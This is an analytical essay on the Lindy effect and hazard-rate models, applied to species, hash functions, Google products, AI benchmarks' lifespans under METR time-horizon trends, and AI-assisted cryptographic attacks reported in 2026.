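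Laplace assumed that every possible share of white balls was initially equally likely. If the share is w, the chance of n white balls in a row is wⁿ, so a long white run is evidence that w is high. Averaging over w gives Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance that the next ball is black at 1/(n + 2). After 10 white balls the chance is 1 in 12, and after 100 it is 1 in 102. The chance of at least m more white balls is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so after 10 there is an even chance of at least 11 more. The forecast gets longer only because the person drawing the balls has learned more about the urn's contents, which never change.

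Ord carries the argument over to continuous time. Let the hazard rate be a constant k, and suppose the forecaster thinks every value between 0 and some maximum K equally likely. For a known k, the survival function is exp(−kt). Averaging over the possible values gives

S(t) = (1 − exp(−Kt)) / (Kt).

As t grows, exp(−Kt) quickly becomes negligible, so S(t) ≈ 1/(Kt), the power law with exponent 1, and the forecaster's effective hazard rate approaches 1/t. If K is 1 per year, median remaining life is 1.6 years for something new, 2.0 years at age one and 5.1 years at age five. From then on, it almost exactly equals age.

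Gott's rule implies the same hazard rate, but here the rate follows from an assumption that a forecaster can examine. The forecaster can also replace the flat range with another distribution of hazard rates. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes a result by Sozou, who studied why people and animals value delayed rewards less. A reward may disappear while its owner waits, at a rate the owner doesn't know. If the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with mean c, the chance that the reward survives to time t is exactly 1/(1 + ct). Median remaining life at age t is then t + 1/c, which is always 1/c longer than the Lindy estimate.

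In both cases, there is a substantial chance that the hazard k is very close to zero. If the forecaster considers such hazards less plausible, so that their probability density falls in proportion to k as k approaches zero, the exponent becomes 2 and median remaining life drops to 41% of age. The familiar estimate of "as long again" therefore depends partly on how many nearly permanent things the forecaster thinks there are, a judgement that few people who use the estimate have made deliberately.

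### A random walk towards failure

Ord describes another mechanism, which Taleb suggested. Every member of a population starts with the same level of health, which then moves up and down at random with no overall trend. A member dies when its health hits a floor, called an absorbing barrier. Old survivors tend to be those whose health has risen far above the floor, so they are likely to last longer.

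The typical distance a random walk covers grows as √t, and in the long run the chance S(t) that it has never touched the floor shrinks as 1/√t, so the exponent is 1/2. Age must quadruple before survival halves, which makes median remaining life three times present age. This doesn't apply to new members, which rarely fail at first because their health needs time to reach the floor. The result also requires that health has no steady downward trend.

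Something similar may happen to species. *Scientists may have cracked the 'aging process' in species*, from the University of Kansas, describes a study of fossil zooplankton by Saulsbury and colleagues. They tested a theory in which a species starts with a small population and either dies out or survives until its population is large enough to make it safer. The theory predicted the fossils' survival pattern well.

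Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, replied that the good fit proved little. He built a simple model in which species do not compete, unlike in the theory Saulsbury's team was defending, and found that it could also produce high extinction rates among young species. Johnson seems right that a falling hazard is not enough to determine why it falls. The fossil genera study avoids part of this objection because it compared a model with growing toughness to one without it.

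The cause matters when forecasting how old things will fare against a new kind of threat. They may be better prepared for it if they have become generally stronger, but if they have merely survived a sorting process, they have shown resistance only to threats they have already met. Tikhonov and colleagues found that two fairly mild extinction events, which removed 12% and 14% of genera, killed an unusually large number of very old ones. Surviving those events may have required different strengths from those that had kept the old genera alive until then.

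### Things that wear out

The mechanisms so far all involve things that stay the same, improve or change without a trend. Ord's most surprising result is that a population can show the Lindy effect even when every member is wearing out.

Let the hazard rate be k × t^β. With β = 1, the hazard doubles between age five and age ten. The forecaster knows β but not the scale k, and again thinks every value from 0 to K equally likely. Averaging the survival curves as before gives, for large t,

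S(t) ≈ (β + 1) / (K × t^(β+1)).

This is another power law, with exponent β + 1. When β = 1, the exponent is 2, so mean remaining life equals age, as in Mandelbrot's version. Median remaining life is 41% of age.

Suppose a buyer of old pumps knows that pumps wear out in this way but that some wear far more slowly than others. For this buyer, a pump that has run for ten years has a median of about 4.1 years left, and one that has run for twenty has about 8.3. Each pump becomes more likely to fail as it ages, but the longer it has run, the more likely it is to be a slow-wearing one. An engineer who had measured a particular pump's wear rate would instead forecast less time left each year.

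The effect gets weaker as β rises. With β = 3, median remaining life is only 19% of age, although it still grows.

### Where the effect stops

The Lindy effect disappears if the hazard rises exponentially with age. If the hazard is k × exp(bt) and k is uncertain in the same way, the average survival curve eventually falls exponentially. Median remaining life then settles at 0.693/b, which is the time the individual hazard takes to double. If the hazard doubles every six months, survivors eventually have a median of about six months left, whether they are five or fifty years old.

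Ord suggests that this is why human lifespans show no Lindy effect, since our hazard rises exponentially in later life. *The Oddity of Heterogeneity* gives a formula for the death rate in a population where some people are frailer than others. The rate climbs with age, then levels off because the frailest people die first, but it doesn't fall. Demographers still disagree about whether very old people reach this plateau. In *Some (mis)Understanding of life Expectancy, with some good news* (2021), on his website Fooled by Randomness, Taleb suggests that they might, with a life expectancy of about two years at both 100 and 120.

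The effect also fades if the hazard has a known positive minimum. In the mixture of fragile and robust members, every hazard was at least 0.05 a year, so median remaining life could never exceed 13.9 years. It had reached 13.6 by age ten, so further survival added almost nothing. A similar limit applies whenever a background risk threatens everything in a group. If companies replaced their safety policies at a rate of 0.10 a year for reasons unrelated to their contents, no promise in those policies could have a median remaining life above 6.9 years, however long it had lasted.

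### What data can refute

Ord distinguishes an empirical Lindy effect, which appears in recorded lifespans, from an epistemic one, which appears in a forecaster's estimates. Data on lifespans can disprove the claim that a population shows the empirical effect.

Some data support the Lindy effect. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) measured how long facts last before newer ones replace them in knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things. In every group of facts, the hazard fell over most of the observed range. A log-normal curve fitted the data better than a Weibull curve. The log-normal hazard rises to a peak before it falls, so the Lindy effect would not cover the youngest facts. The paper notes that a mixture of Weibull lifespans with different time scales would also look roughly log-normal, so sorting would produce a similar curve.

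Other extinction counts go against the Lindy effect. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* found no effect of age on extinction in two fairly stable periods, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. During the mass extinction between them, older insect lineages were clearly more likely to disappear. The paper's speculative explanation is that they had adapted to the conditions that the crisis destroyed. So how a population's hazard varies with age can change when its environment does, and a Lindy effect measured in stable conditions may not hold in a crisis.

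The epistemic effect can occur even when the hazard is constant, as it is for a radioactive atom. If a physicist has a single atom of an unknown radioactive isotope, the longer it lasts, the longer the physicist should expect it to continue. No record of lifespans could refute that reasoning, so a critic would have to challenge the physicist's starting assumptions or supply better evidence, such as the isotope's half-life. Once the physicist knows the half-life, the atom's age no longer affects the forecast.

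This explains why the effect is so sensitive to extra knowledge. Life tables record so many deaths that one person's survival to 60 tells us almost nothing new about human hazard rates. Specific facts can matter even more. Farnam Street's *Nassim Taleb* repeats Taleb's example of a 40-year-old man who, according to actuarial tables, can expect to live another 44 years. That figure should no longer be used once we learn that he has cancer.

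The same article considers the objection that newspapers and landline telephones are old but seem to be dying. It replies that the Lindy effect describes average life expectancy, so single counterexamples don't refute it. That is a fair defence of a claim about technologies in general, but it doesn't justify predicting a long future for a particular newspaper whose sales are falling.

### Perishable and non-perishable things

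Taleb applies the Lindy effect to non-perishable things, such as books, whose life expectancy may lengthen with each extra day they survive, while that of perishable things, such as people, shortens. In his mathematical note, he makes this distinction slightly less clear by modelling perishable things with a constant hazard, under which their expected remaining life stays the same as they age.

Animals and plants provide a stronger objection. Ecologists classify species by plotting the share still alive, on a logarithmic scale, against age. *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* explains that a straight line means a constant hazard, a curve that steepens with age means a rising hazard, and a curve that is steepest at the start means a falling one. Ord notes that the hazard falls with age for many insects, frogs and grasses. They produce huge numbers of offspring, most of which die very young,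 so an individual that survives the early period has a longer expected remaining life than a newborn. These organisms are perishable, and ageing may eventually raise their hazard again, but they show the Lindy effect for much of their lives.

Taleb also says the effect applies at every level of detail, to each type of car as well as to cars in general. Radioactive atoms are a counterexample. Atoms of any one isotope have a constant hazard, so they show no Lindy effect, but a collection of many isotopes does show one because the short-lived isotopes decay first.

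The perishable test therefore gets some cases wrong. A forecaster would do better to ask how much hazard rates vary within the reference class, the set of past cases behind the forecast. Benchmarks could easily resemble the isotopes. If easy benchmarks saturate within months and hard ones last for years, data on all benchmarks could show remaining life growing with age even if the hazard was constant at each level of difficulty. A forecaster who already knew a benchmark's difficulty would then learn nothing more from its age.

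## Lifespans that end when AI capability crosses a threshold

A forecaster who knows how hard a benchmark is can ignore its age and estimate when models will be good enough to beat it. The same approach works for an oversight technique that relies on models being unable to do something, or for a rule written for weaker systems. Each has a capability threshold, the level of AI ability at which it stops being useful.

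### A fixed threshold and a steady climb

Suppose the threshold is D doublings above the level of the best models at launch, and capability doubles every d months. The total lifespan is then D × d months, and after t months, D × d − t months remain. If the threshold is 16 times the launch level, D = 4, because 2⁴ = 16.

| Doubling time | Total lifespan | Remaining life at 12 months | Lindy estimate at 12 months |
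|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 28 months | 16 months | 12 months |
| 4 months | 16 months | 4 months | 12 months |

Remaining life falls by one month with each month of age, as with Caves's 30-minute timer. The Lindy estimate instead rises with age. It is 12 months in both rows because it does not depend on how fast models improve, and in the second row it is three times too long.

In this model, making a benchmark twice as hard adds one doubling to D, which extends the benchmark's life by only four months at the faster pace. Its designers would have to make it 64 times as hard to gain two years.

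### Measuring capability in hours of human work

To use the model, a forecaster needs a scale on which capability can keep doubling, which rules out percentage scores because they stop at 100. The best-known alternative comes from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, where length is how long a human expert takes. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI model spends on it.

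METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes and note that METR had no valid human timings for 29% of the 228 tasks, so it used an expert's estimate for those.

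In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days (about 6.5 months) over the whole record and 130.8 days (about 4.3 months) for models released since 2023. With an older version of the task suite, the estimate for models released since 2023 was 165.3 days. For a threshold four doublings away, that change alone shortens the forecast from 22 months to 17.

METR's own task suite is a real case similar to the worked example. When METR introduced its time-horizon measure in March 2025, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 59 minutes (Ord, 2025, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*). On May 8, 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Sixteen hours is about four doublings above 59 minutes, so the suite would have lasted 28 months at the seven-month doubling time METR first reported,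 or 16 months at a four-month doubling time. It lasted less than 14 months. The survival curves in Ord's paper, and the later fits by Gus Hamilton discussed in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, describe agents' success over task length rather than how many months a test stays useful.

This case favours the threshold model, because nobody named 16 hours as the limit in advance. METR had also enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, so the original tasks would probably have run out sooner. Even so, the model did well only with the faster pace. When the suite was 12 months old, it had less than two months left, but the Lindy estimate was 12 months and the threshold model with the seven-month doubling time gave 16.

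Measurements become very imprecise near the limit. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks are that long. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March considered that forecast much too conservative.

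The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human timings through to the results. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. In March, METR (2026) estimated very tentatively that correcting for noise in task lengths might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%. That is half a doubling, or two months at the current pace, so the correction would have little effect on a forecast of lifespans.

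A more serious problem is that multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons with a flexible curve in place of METR's straight line and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, but a forecaster who counts doublings between 2 and 30 minutes will overestimate how long a threshold in that range will last.

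METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, with success criteria that a program can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use models internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred METR horizons for these models from a separate capability index, which may explain part of the gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. A coding benchmark and a rule about AI doing real research could therefore have very different lifespans, even if their thresholds correspond to the same METR horizon.

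METR has tried to close this gap with its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But METR's staff did not judge any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. For thresholds that depend on judgement, forecasters do not yet have a doubling time they could put into the model with much confidence.

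### Noise and unknown thresholds

Capability does not climb perfectly steadily, since new models arrive irregularly and some improve more than others. The simplest way to allow for this is a random walk with an upward trend. Measure capability in doublings since launch, let it rise by 1/d a month on average, and let its random ups and downs have a standard deviation of σ√t after t months. The lifespan is the time at which the walk first reaches D. It follows an inverse Gaussian distribution, with density

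f(t) = D / (σ√(2πt³)) × exp(−(D − t/d)² / (2σ²t)).

The average lifespan is still D × d. With four doublings left, a four-month doubling time and σ = 0.25, the average is 16 months and the standard deviation is 4 months.

| Age | Median remaining life | Lindy estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New | 15.5 months | – |
| 12 months | 4.3 months | 12 months |
| 20 months | 2.1 months | 20 months |

For very old survivors, median remaining life levels off at about 1.4 months. Unlike Taleb's random walk, the one in this model has a trend that pushes capability towards the threshold, so the chance of a very long life shrinks exponentially instead of following a power law. A 20-month-old benchmark has less than a 1 in 3,000 chance of lasting another 20 months, compared with 1 in 2 under the Lindy estimate.

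Age is more informative when the forecaster doesn't know the threshold, because each month of survival rules out more of the low values. How much this lengthens the forecast depends on what the forecaster believed at the start. The next table again assumes a steady climb with a four-month doubling time.

| Belief about the threshold | Median remaining life at 12 months | At 24 months |
|---|---|---|
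| Exactly 4 doublings above launch | 4 months | already over |
| Anywhere from 0 to 8 doublings above launch, all equally likely | 10 months | 4 months |
| Even chance that it is more than twice the level reached so far | 4 months | 4 months |
| Even chance that more doublings remain than have already passed | 12 months | 24 months |

The third row assumes a Pareto distribution over capability levels, with exponent 1. The hazard is constant, so age doesn't help predict how much longer a lifespan will last, even though the distribution allows for some extremely high thresholds. This is because capability grows exponentially, and each doubling takes the same number of months however high the level. Only the last row gives the Lindy estimate, and it requires far wider uncertainty about the threshold. After 24 months, models have passed six doublings, so the forecaster must see an even chance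 that the threshold is more than 12 doublings above launch, which is 4,096 times the original level. That is hard to believe of most benchmarks, because their makers have at least a rough idea of how hard the tasks are.

Most of this reasoning is unnecessary when a benchmark's current score is known. If capability follows a random walk with a known pace and threshold, its future depends only on its current level, so two benchmarks with two doublings left have the same prospects even if one is a year older. In March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, METR's suite was 0.4 doublings from its 16-hour limit. At a four-month doubling time, that left about 1.7 months, and the warning came two months later. The match is this close partly by luck, because the 12-hour estimate has a wide interval. Starting from the interval's lower end of 5.3 hours, the same calculation gives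 6.4 months, which is still closer to the actual two months than the Lindy estimate of 12 months.

Age is still useful alongside the score, because dividing the months since launch by the doublings gained gives the average number of months per doubling. Age also matters when nobody can measure how close capability is to the threshold, or when growth may have stopped below it. If a test is still useful long after its expected end, models may never beat it, but a forecaster who has the scores would see them level off without having to infer this from age.

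### Whether the trend will last

The threshold model's forecast of a benchmark's lifespan depends on a guess about how long the capability trend will last. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data do not support exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out looking exponential and then levels off, to the time horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was June 6, 2025. The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

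That comparison favors the sigmoid. METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, but the errors are measured in raw minutes, so the few longest horizons dominate them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves are not directly comparable and that they tested the fit only on the data used to make it. METR objects that the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

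Results from later models are strong evidence against the simple sigmoid. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection date with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve passing near it would level off at around four and a half hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 later exceeded that ceiling even at the bottom of its 95% interval, though METR had changed its task suite by then.

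The paper's second model treats capability as the product of two sigmoids, one for base models and one for the reasoning training that OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids can keep growing rapidly until the last one passes its inflection point, and then levels off. They estimate the inflection points at November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. On this view, a run of separate breakthroughs can look like one smooth exponential, which will end if the breakthroughs stop. Neither the failure of the simple sigmoid nor a good exponential fit to past horizons rules this out. The conference version has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract still says the aim is to show how fragile the forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous one.

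The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, accepts that every exponential ends but argues that this doesn't help anyone predict when. He lists forecasters who kept wrongly expecting a trend to flatten, including the UN on falling birth rates and energy analysts on solar power, and puts Ge and colleagues first. He says it is best to understand the process behind a trend, and that someone who can't should expect the trend to continue for about as long as it already has. By that rule, a current era of AI that began in 2019 would last about another seven years, with a 22% chance of lasting less than two. The 22% comes from Gott's formula, 1 − 7/(7 + 2).

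Alexander is right that "it must level off eventually" is no reason to expect levelling off soon, but his seven-year estimate is much less secure. With the Pareto exponent of 2 that Taleb prefers, the median falls to 2.9 years and the chance of less than two years rises to 40%. The starting date matters as much. Alexander's rule measures a trend's age from the last time it changed shape, and METR's figures show faster doubling since 2023. A trend that began then is about three years old, and his rule also gives it a 40% chance of ending within two years. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander applies the same rule to the wait for another invention as important as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, and gets nine years. For one as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he gets sixteen.

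The failed forecasts he lists all concern trends that continued. He does mention one trend that stopped, the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then levelled off at about 3,500 km/h. A fair test would have to include every trend under way on some past date, as Gott did with the theatres.

The trend could also end because progress speeds up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report on Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. If time horizons also grew twice as fast, the 16 months left in the first row of the worked example would become 8. The end of the old trend is therefore a reason to rely on a benchmark for longer only if progress has slowed.

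Alexander's rule also conflicts with the Lindy estimate for benchmarks. The Lindy estimate gives a two-year-old benchmark an even chance of lasting two more years. But if its threshold is four doublings above today's best models and capability doubles every four months, models will reach the threshold in 16 months if the trend continues. Alexander's rule gives the trend an 84% chance of lasting that long, so the benchmark has at most a 16% chance of surviving two years. Benchmarks end because capability grows, so it makes more sense to forecast the trend first and work out the benchmark's life from it. Anyone who still gives the benchmark an even chance has to expect growth to slow soon or believe that the threshold is at least six doublings away.

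## Fitting hazard models to past lifespans: evidence from technologies

When nobody can measure how close AI is to a capability threshold, forecasters can look at how long similar things have lasted. Technologies have the best records, but these are often short, and the forecast depends heavily on which cases the records include and which curve the forecaster fits to them.

### A survival curve from six hash functions

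A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of bits, called its fingerprint. Software compares fingerprints to check that nobody has altered a file. This check stops being safe once someone finds a collision, meaning two different files with the same fingerprint. The table gives the age of six well-known hash functions at their first public collision, or at the end of 2025 if there was none.

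| Hash function | Published | First public collision | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD4 | 1990 | 1995 | 5 |
| SHA-3 | 2015 | none | at least 10 |
| SHA-0 | 1993 | 2004 | 11 |
| MD5 | 1992 | 2004 | 12 |
| SHA-1 | 1995 | 2017 | 22 |
| SHA-2 | 2001 | none | at least 24 |

The full Kaplan–Meier method recalculates survival at each age when something ends, instead of once a year. All six functions reached age 5, when MD4 ended, so survival fell to 5/6, or 0.83. SHA-3 had only reached age 10 when the records closed, so four functions were left at age 11, when SHA-0 ended and survival fell by a quarter to 0.63. MD5 was one of three functions left at age 12, when it ended and survival fell by a third to 0.42. SHA-1 was one of two left at age 22, when it ended and survival halved to 0.21. The curve first drops below 0.50 at age 12, so the estimated median lifespan is 12 years.

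Measured lifespans also depend on which event counts as the end. Cryptographers often publish a theoretical attack years before it is practical to run, as they did for SHA-0 in 1998 and SHA-1 in 2005. Counting those attacks as the end cuts SHA-1's lifespan from 22 years to 10 and the median from 12 to 10. Formal retirement comes much later. NIST, the US standards agency, has given SHA-1 until the end of 2030, and Keyfactor, which sells certificate-management software, notes that many organisations still haven't finished replacing it.

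### Adding a feature with Cox regression

Cox regression estimates how much a feature raises or lowers the hazard:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here x is 1 for cases with the feature and 0 for the others, and h₀ is the hazard without it. The hazard ratio, r, is exp(β). The method assumes that r is the same at every age, but h₀ can have any shape, because the method uses only which case ended each time, not the time between endings.

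For example, let x be 1 for MD4 and MD5, whose fingerprints are only 128 bits long. When MD4 ended, two functions had hazard r × h₀ and four had hazard h₀, so the chance that MD4 would be the one to end was r/(2r + 4). The same reasoning gives 1/(r + 3) for SHA-0, r/(r + 2) for MD5 and 1/2 for SHA-1. The product of these four chances is largest when r is 1 + √13, or about 4.6. Short fingerprints therefore seem to multiply the hazard by 4.6, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 51. Four endings are too few to show whether short fingerprints raise or lower the hazard.

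*Predicting Google closures* (Gwern Branwen, 2013) covered far more cases, with 350 Google products, 123 of which Google had closed or was about to close. The median lifespan was 2,824 days, or 7.7 years. Social products had 1.94 times the hazard of others (95% interval 1.16 to 3.25). The strongest predictor was the number of web pages that mentioned a product, but Branwen counted the pages in 2013, after many of the closures, and warned that a closure could have changed the count.

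Branwen then used the model to estimate each of 15 products' chances of surviving another five years. The model's probabilities added up to 11.4 survivors, Branwen's own guesses added up to 12.3, and 14 products survived. The model gave Google Docs a 63% chance, while Branwen gave it 95%, reasoning that no company would drop the core of its office software. Fifteen mostly famous products are a weak test, but they show that one important fact about a case can be more useful for forecasting than several measured features.

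The closure rate was high for young products and lower for old ones, as the Lindy effect would predict. However, it began to fall only at around 2,000 days, and the only products much older than that were the few Google launched in about 2005 or earlier. After allowing for other features, Branwen estimated that products from before 2005 had 0.37 times the hazard of later ones, though the estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The old products may therefore have lasted because of when Google launched them rather than their age. Many closures also came in late 2011 and 2012, after Larry Page became chief executive and set out to narrow the company's focus, which put products of all ages at risk at the same time.

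### Choosing a curve

A Kaplan–Meier curve stops at the oldest case, so forecasting beyond that age requires fitting a formula. The usual choices are the exponential, the Weibull and the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the lifespan follows a bell curve. To fit one, the forecaster multiplies together the density f(t) for every completed lifespan and the survival probability S(t) for every censored one, then picks the parameters that maximize the product, L. For the exponential, the estimated hazard is the number of endings divided by the total years observed. The hash functions had 4 endings in 84 years of observation, or 0.048 a year.

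A curve with more parameters almost always fits better, so statisticians often compare curves by the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, which adds a penalty for each parameter:

AIC = 2 × (number of parameters) − 2 × ln L

A lower value is better. These are the results for the six hash functions:

| Curve | AIC | Median life when new | Median remaining life of SHA-2 at age 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
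| Exponential | 34.4 | 15 years | 15 years |
| Weibull, k = 1.9 | 34.4 | 16 years | 5 years |
| Log-normal | 34.1 | 15 years | 9 years |

The curves fit almost equally well and give similar forecasts for a new hash function, but their forecasts for SHA-2 differ by a factor of three. The Lindy estimate for SHA-2 is 24 years, longer than any of the curves' forecasts. There are too few cases to show reliably how hazard changes with age, so the forecaster largely has to guess this when choosing a curve.

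Larger samples make it easier to choose between curves, but they don't always show which one fits best. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied software flaws that a private group of researchers had found and mostly kept secret to use for breaking into systems. Such a flaw loses much of its value when somebody else finds it and makes it public. Among 127 flaws, the median time until this public discovery was 5.07 years, with a 95% interval from 3.71 to 7.55. All three curves fitted reasonably well. Ablon and Bogart chose the exponential because the hazard looked roughly constant, and estimated an average life of 6.9 years.

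Their choice of an exponential curve seems reasonable. With that average, the curve implies that a quarter of flaws become public within 2.0 years and a quarter last beyond 9.6. The actual figures were 1.5 and 9.5, so the hazard may have been somewhat higher at the start, but there is little sign of a strong Lindy effect. If the hazard is constant, the median remaining life of a secret flaw is about 4.8 years, whatever its age.

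Ablon and Bogart also tested whether the type of flaw, the platform, the type of source code or the type of attack predicted lifespan. None was a statistically significant predictor, though they note that the sample may have been too small to detect one. They left out 13 flaws in software that its makers no longer maintained, because nobody would ever patch them. An estimate of how long flaws stay usable should probably include those 13, which would make the typical lifespan longer.

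Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raises a more basic problem with the end point. The study recorded when flaws became public, but critics of keeping flaws secret worry more that a hostile intelligence agency will find the same flaw and keep it secret too. The study's data also end in 2016. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* argues that AI is making flaws cheaper and faster to find, with less need for scarce experts. If AI has tripled the hazard, for example, the median remaining life is now 1.6 years instead of 4.8, and a forecaster could not have predicted the change from the old records.

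### Errors that distort the hazard

The simplest mistake is to study only things that have ended. Branwen started with a list of 39 closed Google products, which had an average life of 1,459 days. After adding more closures and the products still running, Branwen found a median about twice as long.

The opposite mistake, missing things that ended early, usually hides a real Lindy effect, although people often blame it for false ones. It makes lifespans look longer overall, but it also removes the early endings that make the hazard high at first. Branwen notes that if the Google list lacks short-lived products, the true hazard falls even more steeply than the estimate from the list.

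The six hash functions have this problem, since all were famous before the table was made. NIST's contest to choose SHA-3 attracted 64 entries, and cryptographers broke many of them within about a year. Adding those entries would greatly raise the early hazard and could turn the rising Weibull hazard into a falling one. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether the reference class is every proposed hash function or only those that became standards. For SHA-2, the standards are clearly the better comparison.

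Mixed populations, like the old pumps, can show a Lindy effect even while every member wears out. *Not All Memories Age the Same* includes a test of this on simulated facts. One group had a planted Weibull shape of 1.20, but some settings and individuals had much faster turnover than others. A single curve fitted to the whole group gave a shape of 0.90, which wrongly suggests a falling hazard. Mixing doesn't explain every error in the test, since another group had a planted shape of 0.80 and an estimate of 1.03.

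The same study followed 11,157 facts from 107 Wikipedia articles and found a median lifetime of 99 days. Opening sentences had a median of 43 days, while the categories at the foot of an article lasted for the whole period. Pooling the two would also make the hazard seem to fall. However, when the study grouped facts with similar behaviour, the shape parameters still ranged from 0.17 to 0.70, well below 1. The study sampled only 50 of up to 500 revisions of each article, so it must have missed many facts that editors quickly replaced.

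In simulated patient records, nine of ten groups also had a falling hazard. Chemotherapy drugs were the exception, with a shape parameter of 1.48, because doctors give them in courses of planned length. Promises with a fixed expiry date would probably show a similar pattern.

Late entry can also create a false Lindy effect. For products that Google had bought, Branwen counted age from the day of purchase, although some had already existed for years. Jones, who studied 134 closed Google services, warns that this makes some lifespans too short. It can also make the hazard seem to fall with age. Suppose every product lasts exactly ten years, and a company builds half of its products and buys the other half at age eight. If lifespans are counted from launch or purchase, half the products end after two years and the rest after ten. Products that get past year two then seem much safer, even though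 every product closes at the same age.

Using the true launch date is not enough to fix this, because a product bought at age eight could not have entered the data if it had failed at age three. It should count as at risk only from age eight. The same correction applies to a list of benchmarks begun in 2024. An older benchmark is on the list only because it was still in use then, so its earlier years are not evidence of how often young benchmarks fail.

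### When experts try to end the thing

Cryptographic schemes are a hard case for all these methods because skilled people are constantly trying to break them. In 2026 AI systems began looking for attacks too. In July, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The model needed about 60 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). The attack cut the estimated work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, but the larger versions remained impractical to break.

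Qtonic Quantum points out that researchers had been able to try to break HAWK since 2022 and that it had passed two rounds of expert review. Its designers withdrew it 17 hours after the attack became public, although Anthropic had told them about the attack in June. By the Lindy estimate, HAWK had an even chance of lasting about four more years on the day before the attack became public. A hazard model fitted to earlier schemes might have done no better, because those schemes had faced only human attackers.

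Other attacks in 2026 weakened old schemes without breaking the ones in common use. RSA, which dates from 1977, relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher factored an 896-bit number in September with Claude's help. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents and human cryptographers found ways to forge signatures and factor keys for 1024-bit RSA with less computation. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) puts the reduction at a factor of 3.5, and its headline gives a figure of four billion queries for a single forgery. NIST had stopped approving new signatures with 1024-bit keys at the end of 2013, almost 13 years earlier. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026)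 notes that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure against these attacks.

The lattice results that Anthropic published on November 30 are harder to classify. Lattice cryptography relies on difficult problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, and underlies two NIST standards for resisting quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. An internal Claude model found a quantum attack whose running time grows much more slowly with n, one measure of the problem's size, than cryptographers had expected. For some of these problems, the time is roughly n raised to a multiple of log n, which is far less than exponential when n is large.

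A panel of cryptographers assessed the attack in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The two standards keep n fixed at 256 and gain security by adding more components, so the speedup does not apply as they scale up. At their actual sizes, the attack is much slower than older ones, and using it to break even the smallest versions would take a quantum computer far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. Anthropic also found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and some of its other results strengthened the case for lattices without the special structure that the new attack exploits.

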